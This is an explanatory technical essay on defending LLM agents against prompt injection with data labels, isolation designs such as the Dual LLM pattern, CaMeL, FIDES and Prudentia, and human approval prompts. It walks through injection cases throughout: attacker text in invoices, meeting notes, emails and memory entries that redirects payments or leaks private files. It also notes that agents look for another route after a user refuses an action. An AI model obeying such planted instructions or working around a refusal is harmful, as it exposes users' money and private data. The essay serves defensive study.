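A summary that a model writes to shorten a long context is model output, so it should inherit the join of the labels on everything it summarises, even after the software deletes the original messages.

Current agents could easily mislabel summaries. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex inserted all 1,108 recorded automatic summaries as if they were messages from the user. A loop that labels user messages as trusted and public would then give the same label to a summary of a stranger's web page and Maria's payslip.

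Fei and colleagues studied a different safeguard, in which software derives an agent's permissions from the user's request, and found that it failed because of the same confusion. In one test, the user had stated whom to pay, and an attacker's notice gave a different account number as ordinary data. When the software derived permissions from a summary, it allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91 per cent of cases with one model and 59 per cent with another. It never did so when it used the user's own words. They propose keeping an authenticated copy of each user message for the permission check and giving the summary only to the agent. A labelled loop could likewise keep the user's messages trusted and label the summary by its sources.

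Microsoft is considering whether labels could be relaxed as an agent summarises its context. This would reduce label creep, but it would be sound only if the model wrote the summary without access to the restricted text.

Labels also need to outlast a session. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on ChatGPT's Mac application in which a malicious document or website planted an instruction in the assistant's long-term memory. From then on, the application sent the user's conversations to the attacker. If the memory entry had kept an untrusted label, the application could have treated it in later sessions with the same caution as its source.

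*SPA* stores labels this way. Suppose an agent saves the details of an invoice on Monday, including a bank account number that an attacker inserted, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice. *SPA*'s planner receives only a description of the saved item. When the plan runs, the software fetches the account number along with its untrusted label, and rejects the payment if the policy requires a trusted account.

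*SPA* with label checks held attack success to 0.2 per cent on a version of AgentDojo extended to tasks that span several requests. Agents retrieved a saved result in 89.9 per cent of the cases where they needed one, compared with 95.4 per cent without the checks. Task completion fell much further, from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent, so the checks often stopped agents from acting on saved data they had found.

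## Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Label creep happens because the planner reads everything the tools return. In the lunch example, it didn't need to read the restaurant's web page or Maria's payslip. It only had to get the right text to the right tool, and it could do that using a name such as "payslip" if ordinary software stored the text under that name. Programmers call this passing data by reference. Text that never enters the planner's context can't tighten the context label, and an instruction hidden in that text can't directly change which tool the planner calls next.

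### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison advises expecting the quarantined model to act against the user at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between the two models, runs the tools and stores the results.

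Suppose the user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model, stores the answer as $VAR2 and reports that the summary is ready. The privileged model then has the controller show $VAR2 to the user. It never receives the summary itself, because a summary can repeat an attacker's instruction. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model's answer must come from a fixed list of categories, the controller can verify the answer and pass it to the privileged model.

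He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. A malicious email could also make the quarantined model write a summary that asks the user to copy a block of encoded text into a website, and the block could contain her private data. If she pastes a stranger's text into her request, it goes straight to the privileged model.

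### CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind found another weakness in Willison's design, which he acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose a user asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a sensible plan, but the quarantined model has to extract the address, and an instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. Changing that one value in the plan is enough for the attacker to steal the document.

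The researchers' system, CaMeL, tracks where each value came from. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python, a common programming language. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined_model("Which document?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Bob's address?", notes)
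document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

CaMeL's interpreter runs the program one step at a time and tags each value with its sources and who may read it. If outsiders may have written to the notes, the address is untrusted too, because the program derived it from the notes. Before the last step, the interpreter checks a policy that requires a trusted recipient. The address fails this check, so CaMeL can ask the user to approve it. A policy could also compare the address with the list of people who may read the document.

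The model writes the program before any tool has run, so an instruction in the notes can't add a step to it. The program can contain conditions, such as creating a calendar event only if an email asks for a meeting. The email then influences whether the event exists, even if none of its text appears in the event. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that CaMeL's interpreter takes such conditions into account when it checks a tool call, though they also found gaps in its tracking.

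A model's programs often fail the first time, and the model needs to know why to fix them. An error message can contain text from the data, so it can carry an injected instruction back to the planner. CaMeL censors these messages. Garby and colleagues built an agent that first tests each program on artificial data, where every response is safe to read, and runs it on the real data only once it works.

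Willison points out that CaMeL can improve privacy. Its privileged model receives only the user's request, so the company hosting that model never sees what the tools return. The quarantined model has an easier job and can be smaller, perhaps small enough to run on the user's own machine. If Anna's company had used this design to book Jonas's hotel, the hosted planner would not have received his travel request, but the search service could still have received details from that request.

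### FIDES

FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the planner chooses one tool call at a time. It hides a result only when showing it would tighten the context label. If a field in the result has the label ℓ and the context has the label c, the software stores the field in a variable whenever:

ℓ ⋢ c

Data labelled ℓ may not flow to a context labelled c. The software checks each field separately, so in a list of bank transactions, the planner may see the amounts and dates but only variable names in place of the descriptions, which outsiders can write.

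The planner can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the variable, and the software stores the answer in a new variable labeled with the join of the labels involved. If neither is enough, the planner can open the variable, but then the text enters the context and the context label becomes more restrictive.

Costa and colleagues work through a request to summarise the user's three newest emails and send the summary to someone on Slack. Suppose one email contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to an attacker. A basic planner reads all three emails, so its context becomes untrusted. It writes the summary and tries to send it, but the trusted-action policy blocks the message. Without the policy, the planner might have obeyed the attacker. FIDES handles the request as follows:

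| Tool call | What the planner gets back | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read three emails | The name of a variable, "emails" | Trusted |
| Ask the quarantined model to summarise "emails" | The name of a variable, "summary" | Trusted |
| Send "summary" to the person the user named | Confirmation | Trusted |

The user's request determined both the tool and the recipient, so the agent can send the message. The summary is still untrusted, and the attacker's email may have made the quarantined model leave something out or return nothing. A company could prevent this by requiring trusted arguments as well, but then the agent could never send a summary of outside mail.

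The same method would allow the payroll manager's lunch invitation to be sent. The software would store the web page, the calendar and the payslip in separate variables. It would query a quarantined model once to check Maria's overtime, and again to choose a time from the calendar and the opening hours and write the invitation. Because the second query would not use the payslip, the invitation would have the label (untrusted, {manager, Maria, Jonas}) and could go to both guests. Nobody has yet shown how well FIDES does this in practice, because Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data in their experiments and relied on the policy checks to protect secrets.

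Isolation can be temporary instead of a permanent division between two models. Garby and colleagues built a programming language in which an agent can copy its conversation, clear the copy, have a model read untrusted text in the copy, and then return to the original. *APPA* similarly adds an isolated branch to an ordinary agent when the agent needs one.

### Which tasks a planner can do without looking

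Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of actions solves it whatever the data turns out to be. Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the possible states of the data, and let T(d) be the set of action sequences that solve the task when the data is d. The task is data-independent if the sets have at least one sequence in common:

T(d₁) ∩ T(d₂) ∩ … ≠ ∅

Passing on a variable counts as the same action whatever the variable contains. Forwarding three emails is therefore data-independent, and so is summarising them, although summarising requires a quarantined model. A task is data-dependent if different data calls for different actions, such as creating a calendar event only if one of the emails proposes a meeting.

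| Task | Basic planner with the trusted-action policy | FIDES | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward three emails | Blocked after reading | Passes a variable | Passes a variable |
| Summarise them and send the summary | Blocked after reading | Uses a quarantined model | Uses a quarantined model |
| Create an event if an email proposes a meeting | Blocked after reading | Must see at least a yes or no | Can plan both cases, but a policy may refuse the event |
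| Do whatever a to-do list says | Blocked if the list is untrusted | Must open the list, and is then blocked too | Can't plan for tasks it hasn't seen |

For the meeting, a FIDES policy may let a yes-or-no answer influence the action on the grounds that an attacker can do little with one bit. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied FIDES to agents that operate a computer and found that the planner could not see whether a check on the environment had succeeded, so it could not change course. The paper's design therefore lets the planner read yes-or-no results. Because a planner that keeps asking about one hidden item can eventually reconstruct all of it, the design also limits how often the planner can reuse a variable and how long a task can run.

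CaMeL's planner can sometimes get around the limit on unforeseen tasks. When Garby and colleagues gave CaMeL the task of following the instructions in a file, the planner sometimes wrote a program that read the instructions and had a case for each available tool. Such a program works like an ordinary agent, because the file's contents determine which tools run. With the policy checks off, attackers succeeded this way in two runs, so the division between models doesn't guarantee that untrusted text has no effect on the choice of tools.

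### What FIDES achieved

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025 with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks genuinely succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES, whose planner could still open a variable and follow instructions inside it. None succeeded against a planner that could never open variables. With the checks on, no attack that broke the policies succeeded against any planner, including the basic one. The policies therefore provide the security guarantee, and the variables restore some of the usefulness lost to the policies.

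The result covers only actions that the policies forbade. An injected instruction could still add an event without participants to the user's calendar, or put praise for a particular hotel into a travel recommendation. The policies were also looser than the strict trusted-action rule. For payments and similar actions, they checked that the planner had chosen the action in a trusted context, but not the labels on its arguments. They would have allowed a payment to an account number that a quarantined model had copied from an attacker's invoice, the same weakness as with Bob's address. FIDES can check arguments too, but doing so would probably have blocked more of the user's tasks.

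With policy checks on and no attack under way, the planners completed these shares of the user tasks:

| Environment | Data-independent tasks | Basic, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | Basic, o1 | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 95.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 90.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 56.2% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 57.1% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
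| Average | 74.6% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

On average, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. It did worse in Travel, where hiding data helped little and the models sometimes mishandled the variables.

In Banking and Slack, FIDES with o1 completed close to the share of tasks that are data-independent, which is roughly what a perfect planner could complete under these policies. This was partly luck, because planners sometimes got credit for guessing. In one banking task, the user asked the price of a New Year's gift, and a planner that couldn't read the payment descriptions correctly picked the only payment dated 1 January. In another, the user wanted her password changed if there was a suspicious transaction, and the planner changed it because one amount was high, without reading what the payment was for.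 Neither guess broke a policy, but a bank customer might object to both.

A more capable model offset only part of the drop in task completion. Without policy checks, the basic planner completed about 84 per cent of tasks with either GPT-4o or o1. Using variables lowered this to 61 per cent with GPT-4o and 78 per cent with o1, and turning on the policies lowered it further, to 50 and 61 per cent. o1 made far fewer mistakes with variables, but the policies still blocked actions that depended on untrusted text.

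Kolluri and colleagues improved on FIDES by showing the planner the labels and policies and requiring it to justify opening a variable. Without human help, their planner completed up to 9 per cent more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES. When it opens one variable without the user's endorsement, it opens all of them, since an untrusted context can't become any less trusted. This approach is unsuitable for a company that also tracks who may read its data, because each additional secret can shrink the set of people who may receive the agent's output.

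### CaMeL's results and the 2026 reruns

Kolluri and colleagues report that deterministic defences such as FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's developers recorded two successful injections in their own tests. In one, the user asked the agent to pay as instructed in a document that the attacker had altered. The developers consider this kind of attack outside CaMeL's scope. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo counted the injection as successful because the quotation included the attacker's sentence.

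Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two newer models:

| Model | Completed without policies | Completed with policies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

Turning on the policies cut completion by almost half. Both models ended at 18, which suggests that the policies, rather than the models' ability, set the limit. With only 16 different tasks, the margins of error are more than 20 percentage points either way. Banking is also a hard case for this design because so many of its tasks are data-dependent. Garby and colleagues' agent completed 36 of 48 with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its checks, helped by a feature that lets its programs mark chosen untrusted data as trusted.

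The reruns also show how much protection comes from the plan alone. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, the attack needs a tool call that a program for the user's task would never contain, such as a payment when the user has only asked for a list of recent transactions. Among the attacked runs that finished, CaMeL let through 5 of 622 attacks without policies and none of 588 with them.

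### Checking the agent's program before it runs

CaMeL checks a program while it runs, whereas two systems from 2026 check it beforehand, using the type system of an existing programming language. A type describes what kind of value a piece of code produces, such as a whole number, and in some languages it also limits what the code may do while producing that value.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses the type checker of the programming language Haskell to limit what a model's programs can do. Suppose a developer puts an AI calculator on a public website and declares that the programs it writes must return a whole number and do nothing else. A visitor asks it to delete the server's files and then work out the factorial of 5. If the model writes a program that does both, the type checker rejects it because the declared type doesn't allow deleting files.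 The software returns the error to the model, which can try again.

Types can also restrict where data comes from. In another example, an agent compiles a bibliography that may contain only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that adds an entry accepts only values of type Trusted, and the only way to obtain one is to fetch it from DBLP. The agent can sort and filter the entries, but a program that tries to add an invented entry will not run.

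This planner can read what its tools return. Its program can start another agent and include a search result in that agent's prompt, so the new agent can adapt to the result, which CaMeL's planner can't do. The new agent has to obey the same types or stricter ones. If a search result contains an injected instruction, the agent may follow it, but only as far as the types allow.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, which uses the language Scala 3 to apply the idea to secrets. In the paper's example, an agent compares confidential contracts and summarises the changes. Each contract arrives in a container called Classified. The agent can apply a function to the contents only if the compiler can verify that the function has no side effects, such as writing a file or sending a request. The result is also Classified. The agent can therefore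 write code to compare the contracts and have an isolated model summarise the differences, but it can't print the text or send it anywhere. TACIT assumes that the hosted model running the agent may be hostile, whereas FIDES and CaMeL trust their planner. TACIT still has to trust the compiler, the library that defines the containers and any local model that reads the contracts.

According to Garby and colleagues, the Haskell system resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack environment, and TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 across the four environments. Both systems' planners may read an attacker's text before they write their next program, so the type checker has to stop attacks that CaMeL's fixed plan would have ruled out.

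Even with type-checking, the Haskell system completed only 8 of 21 Slack tasks with the policies on, down from 15 without them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. Zhou and colleagues claim higher task completion than CaMeL, but the difference in this comparison is one task. Odersky and colleagues report no significant loss in task performance when agents write code in their restricted language.

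### Is isolation worth the lost tasks?

The case against isolation is that an agent that completes half as many tasks is a poor product, and users will turn the protection off. Quarantined queries also take extra time and tokens. In the CaMeL reruns, the policies cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half and stopped a handful of attacks. If the benchmark's attacks were typical, a company might reasonably keep CaMeL's fixed plan and drop most of the policies.

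AgentDojo's standard attacks are probably not typical, because they tell an agent to make extra tool calls, which a fixed plan prevents. An attacker who knows that a company uses CaMeL would instead try to change a value inside the plan, as with Bob's address, and only a policy on the arguments would stop that. A company could limit the burden of such policies by making them strict for payments and outgoing mail and looser for actions that are easy to undo.

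Kolluri and colleagues object to how benchmarks compare protected and unprotected agents. Commercial agents often ask a person before they delete a file or run a command, but benchmarks let the unprotected agent act freely and count every task it finishes. The protected agent gets no help and fails the task whenever a policy blocks it. This criticism is fair for companies whose agents ask for approval, but it doesn't apply to those that have turned approvals off.

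The design of the policy also affects how many tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied FIDES's policy to AgentDojo's built-in GPT-4o agent, which had none of FIDES's variables, and the agent completed 33.2 per cent of tasks. With a policy based on the provenance of data, it completed 62.5 per cent. By AgentDojo's measure, less than 1 per cent of attacks succeeded under either policy. A company could therefore gain more from improving its policy than from rebuilding its agent.

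A secure agent ought to refuse some of the lost tasks, such as making whatever payment a file specifies. Isolation can't separate the user's wishes from an attacker's in such a task, because the user has let the file's contents determine what the agent does.

The payroll manager's request to deal with her unanswered email has the same problem in a milder form. The right actions depend on what people have written to her, so CaMeL's planner can't write the whole program in advance, and FIDES's planner may have to open a stranger's message, after which it is no longer allowed to act on its own. If she instead asks the agent to send Maria her final payslip, the request specifies the tool, the document and the recipient, so the planner doesn't need to read the stranger's email.

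## Exceptions: declassification, endorsement and human approval

Because a join never removes a restriction, a company-wide count of sick days stays as restricted as the records behind it, and a supplier's email stays untrusted even after the payroll manager has read it and agrees with it. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the example of an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with its user's free times. Noninterference, the strict rule that nothing an outsider receives may depend on private data, would prevent these replies. Costa and colleagues conclude that enforcing such a rule on an agent would essentially mean banning every tool that can write publicly once the agent may have read a secret.

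Useful systems therefore allow deliberate exceptions. Declassification relaxes a confidentiality label so that more people may receive the data. Endorsement raises an integrity label from untrusted to trusted. Approving a single blocked tool call lets it go ahead without changing any labels.

| Exception | Example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Declassification | The manager lets all staff see the sick-day count | Every later use of the count |
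| Endorsement | The manager checks a supplier's email and marks it trusted | Every later action based on the email |
| Approval of a single call | The manager allows one message to a new address | That message only |

### Who can trigger a release

Declassification is dangerous if an attacker can cause it. Under robust declassification, untrusted data may influence neither whether the software releases something nor what it releases. Suppose a company lets its agent publish the average salary of any team. A stranger who can choose the team could pick one whose only member is Maria, and the average would be her salary. The company therefore has to make sure that both the decision to publish and the choice of team come from a trusted source.

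Kolluri and colleagues apply a simple version of this to outgoing data. Their rule requires either a permitted flow or a trusted context, and the trusted context is the exception. It lets the manager tell her agent to send a figure to someone who couldn't normally see it, but the agent can't send it if it has read a stranger's email.

Robust declassification is too strict for the meeting assistant, because an outsider's email determines whether the assistant sends the free times. As Dongol points out, someone would have to endorse the test for whether an email is a meeting request.

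### Answers that carry one bit

Endorsing the result of a yes-or-no test is much safer than endorsing a whole email, because a "yes" has no room for an instruction. FIDES can make this exception automatically. The planner specifies what kind of answer it wants from the quarantined model, and the software prevents the model from generating anything else. Costa and colleagues then add the type of answer to its label, ordering the types by how much information they can carry:

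yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes/no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among three tasks at most about 1.6. A policy can therefore let an untrusted yes/no answer influence an action while still blocking untrusted free text. It can also allow the release of a similarly limited answer about a secret.

A small limit on each answer doesn't limit the total. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so it holds:

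log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.93 bits

An agent could learn any six-digit code from twenty unrestricted yes/no answers by asking whether the code is 500,000 or higher, then halving the remaining range with each further question. Twenty answers are enough to cover the million possible codes because they can distinguish 1,048,576, while nineteen can distinguish at most 524,288. The type labels don't prevent this leak, because the join of twenty yes/no labels is still a yes/no label. The software would need to count the answers about each secret separately.

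The limit should also depend on which questions the agent may ask. If it may only ask whether a guess at the full code is correct, each "no" rules out just one of the million possible codes, and an attacker could need as many as 999,999 guesses to be certain.

For some secrets, such as whether Maria earns more than Jonas, revealing even one bit is too much. An untrusted bit can also have large effects if it decides whether the agent makes a payment. A company should allow this exception only if it would accept any possible answer, even one chosen by an attacker. That is reasonable when the answer decides whether to create a calendar event, but the event's details need a separate check. In the example by Costa and colleagues, a second query copies them from the same untrusted email.

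Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them. Their results therefore don't show how many extra tasks or how many attacks the exception would allow.

### One endorsement or ten approvals

Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues presented in February 2026, builds on FIDES and can ask its user to endorse data. When its planner needs to open a variable that holds untrusted text, it can ask the user to endorse the text so that the context stays trusted. It can also open the text without asking, but then any later consequential action needs approval. The planner should open the text without asking when it only has to report something to the user. In one recorded run, it summarised three appointments and found a password-reset link without interrupting the user.

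Kolluri and colleagues use two measures of how much an agent depends on people. Human-in-the-loop load is the total number of interventions across the tasks the agent completes. Task completion with at most k interventions, written TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with no more than k interventions each. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, completes three with zero, one and three interventions respectively, and fails the fourth. Its load is 4, its TCR@0 is 25 per cent, its TCR@1 is 50 per cent and its TCR@3 is 75 per cent.

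On AgentDojo, FIDES and Prudentia had these results:

| Model | TCR@0, FIDES | TCR@0, Prudentia | Load, FIDES | Load, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 42.5% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 59.1% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 59.4% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

Kolluri and colleagues claim that Prudentia gains up to 9 per cent over FIDES, which refers to the nine-point rise in TCR@0 with o3-mini. They also claim a load up to 1.9 times lower, which comes from o4-mini. The gains with GPT-5 were much larger, but with GPT-4o Prudentia did worse than FIDES on both measures. Load counts only completed tasks, so failing more tasks can lower an agent's load. That explains little of the GPT-4o result, because the two systems' completion rates with unlimited interventions were close, at 61 per cent for Prudentia and 56 per cent for FIDES. Kolluri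 and colleagues find that reasoning models cope better with variables and labels, and GPT-4o is not a reasoning model.

The extra planning also makes Prudentia more expensive than FIDES. With GPT-4o, Prudentia cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task, depending on the environment, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES.

In these tests, Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that would have needed approval but had no people review them. They assumed that a person would allow the harmless calls and stop any that came from an attack.

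Their to-do list example shows how endorsement can save effort. An email contains ten jobs, each of which requires a consequential tool call. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, the user has to approve all ten calls, whereas endorsing the email takes one decision and lets the agent do all ten jobs.

She also takes a larger risk. Suppose an attacker has changed the seventh job to "send the salary file to the auditors" and supplied his own address. After the endorsement, the software treats this instruction as if the user had written it. Because the context is still trusted, the rule for outgoing data allows the message, even though the attacker isn't allowed to read the file. By endorsing the list, she has in effect agreed to declassify whatever it tells the agent to send.

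Ten separate approvals would have shown the user the file and the address before the agent sent the message, but she might have stopped reading closely by the seventh prompt. A sensible compromise is to let her endorse the list for routine jobs and still require her approval for payments and for messages to people who may not read the data. The software should also show her exactly the text the agent will read, because her mail program can hide some of an email's text.

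Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting Prudentia request declassification too. Whether sharing private information is appropriate often depends on the situation, so they prefer approval of each call to a blanket release.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

An approval can cover one precise action or any use of a tool. Dongol compares the two in a small formal model of an agent that handles Alice's email. For each email, Alice approves a reply and the agent sends it. The agent also holds private data that it should never send.

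In the first version, Alice's approval permits the next outgoing message, whatever it contains. Alice approves her reply, but before the agent sends it, the model follows an instruction in an attacker's email to send the private data. The software lets that message through because an approval is available. This uses up the approval, so the software then blocks Alice's reply.

In the second version, Alice approves the exact content of the message, so the software now blocks the private data unless it is identical to her approved reply. Dongol gives a machine-checked proof that an attacker who sees only the content and order of the messages learns nothing extra from such injected messages, provided the model doesn't go on obeying them forever. An attacker who can also time the messages may learn that the private data matches the approved reply, because the injected message then goes out one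 step early.

Dongol proves this for a simple model and does not test a product, but the practical advice to approve exact calls rather than tools is sound. Products often allow broader approvals as well. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve a single action or grant permission for a session or longer. A session-wide permission to send email would be riskier than the approval in Dongol's first version, which covered only one message.

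Even an approval prompt that shows the exact call may not show the user what she needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, if an agent asks to email a stranger the sentence "She earns a little over sixty-two thousand", the prompt may show the exact words but not that they came from the payroll file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action.

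Refusing an exact call may not stop an agent from pursuing the same goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. This is useful if the user objected to a particular file, but not if she objected to the purpose. If she refuses to let an agent email salaries, it might try to post them in a shared document, so the software needs to check that call as well.

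### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that asking users to approve each command or file change leads to approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying close attention after many similar requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of the tool's permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the prompts probably concern safe commands.

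In a test by Anthropic, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, according to the blog Hyrax. Their rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. A classifier blocked 89 per cent. Anthropic had an interest in this comparison because it published the results to support its decision to have the classifier review commands by default. The test also covered coding commands rather than messages containing private data.

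If the figures are right, fatigue is only part of the problem, since the testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even when fresh. Poor prompts could be another part. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* identified user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of the 105, the software had approved actions automatically, for example because the user had turned prompts off, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both).

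Labels can reduce the number of approval prompts. With o3-mini, Kolluri and colleagues compared an agent that asked for approval before every consequential action with one that asked only when an action broke a label policy. The number of prompts fell from 48.2 to 32.4, and both agents completed 62.5 per cent of tasks.

But people don't necessarily make better decisions when they see fewer prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do and when it should ask. These users saw fewer prompts for actions that overstepped the task than users of the other designs, but approved more of those actions. Users themselves approved 133 of the 148 overstepping actions that went ahead. The prompts covered only actions that the users' rules had singled out for review,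 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fewer prompts.

People may judge a whole plan better than individual actions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, compared with about 3 per cent of individual permission prompts. Users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous, but the difference suggests that they do read plans. This lends some support to having users endorse a to-do list once instead of approving ten separate calls.

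These findings weaken the guarantee that labels provide. If the user can override the block on forbidden messages, an attacker only has to get one as far as the approval prompt and hope the user approves it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, make the same objection to endorsement, because it brings back a human judgement that an attacker can target. They consider the deepest open problem in this area to be tasks in which untrusted text must lead to a real action.

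Approval prompts might work better if they showed the data's labels and origin, which an attacker's text can't change, as Kolluri and colleagues suggest. The software could tell the payroll manager that an email reply draws on a file only she may read and that the recipient is outside the company, instead of only asking her whether to send it. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such prompts to future work, so their results don't measure how many attacks the prompts would help people catch.

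A company can also stop users from making some decisions alone, for example by requiring a second person to approve any message to an outsider that draws on payroll data. This protects against one inattentive user but slows legitimate work. If a company uses such rules too widely, people may look for ways around them. Some users in the file-damage reports had already turned off every prompt because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

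## What it can mean for a limit to hold

A company that wants to stop its agent from leaking the payroll file has to decide what counts as a leak. The agent might copy a salary into an email, or it might only answer a question differently because of a salary. Its task might also require it to send some information to an outsider. Computer scientists have written formal standards for these cases, and an agent can meet one standard and fail another. A claim that a system is "provably secure" therefore means little without the standard and assumptions used in the proof.

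### Noninterference

An agent satisfies noninterference if nothing an observer sees depends on the secrets. Suppose an outsider sends the agent a message a, the secrets are s, and obs(a, s) is everything the outsider then sees. For every message a and every pair of possible secrets s₁ and s₂, noninterference requires:

obs(a, s₁) = obs(a, s₂)

Dongol describes an agent that passes. Alice asks it to summarise an email, and it looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. As soon as the agent reads the email, the software removes its tool for fetching web pages. An instruction in the email may still make the model request a web address that contains the account number, but the software blocks the request, so the outsider sees nothing, whatever the account number is.

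The assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free times fails even if nobody attacks it, because its job is to disclose private data. The company could declassify the free times, but someone would have to write a release policy for each task. Dongol adds that a release policy describes what the agent may disclose, which differs from what an injection adds.

### Explicit secrecy

For FIDES, Costa and colleagues chose a weaker standard called explicit secrecy. It forbids an agent to copy secrets to public places, but allows secrets to affect which steps the agent takes. To apply it, take the steps from one run and imagine carrying out exactly the same steps with different secrets. Everything public must come out the same. Let g be the combined effect of those steps on the stored data, and let d₁ ≈ d₂ mean that two versions of the data have the same public part. Then:

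if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

Alice's email summariser fails this test if it keeps its web tool and follows the injected instruction, because a different account number would produce a different web address. Another of Dongol's agents, which passes the test, asks a quarantined model a question about an outsider's email and Alice's private notes, then sends the outsider a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public constants, so each message passes the label check. But an injected instruction can make the answer depend on the notes, and the outsider then learns something about them.

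Costa and colleagues prove that their labelled loop can enforce explicit secrecy. The proof assumes a deterministic model, which always gives the same output for the same context, but many agents use models whose output is partly random. The proof also leaves out side channels such as timing and the length of network packets. Costa and colleagues defend explicit secrecy as a practical compromise already used in web browsers and in TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on phones.

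Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, because control can then leak data efficiently. Agents come close to this case because the model reads data and then chooses a tool. If an outsider can see which of eight tools an agent calls, each choice can carry up to 3 bits, so seven choices could reveal a six-digit code. Leaking a payroll file with thousands of salaries this way would take a very long run. Explicit secrecy may therefore be good enough for large files, but it offers little protection for a short password.

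### Relative security

Dongol proposes comparing an agent with a version of itself that attackers can't mislead. This reference agent runs the same plan under the same software checks, but its model never obeys untrusted text. An agent is relatively secure if an injection reveals nothing that the same plan would not reveal without one. More precisely, if an outsider can use a message a to tell two possible secrets apart, some message b must do the same with the reference agent:

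if agent(a, s₁) ≠ agent(a, s₂), then ref(b, s₁) ≠ ref(b, s₂) for some b

The calendar assistant passes Dongol's test if an outsider writes "send your calendar" and gets the free times without requesting a meeting, because a genuine request would have produced the same information. The assistant fails if it also holds a private reset code and an injection makes it include the code in a reply, because no email could get the code from the reference agent.

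The three standards give different verdicts on Dongol's agents:

| Agent | Noninterference | Explicit secrecy | Relative security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises an email after losing its web tool | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Sends free times to anyone who asks | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Adds the reset code to a reply | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Sends a 1 or a 0 that an injection ties to private notes | Fails | Passes | Fails |

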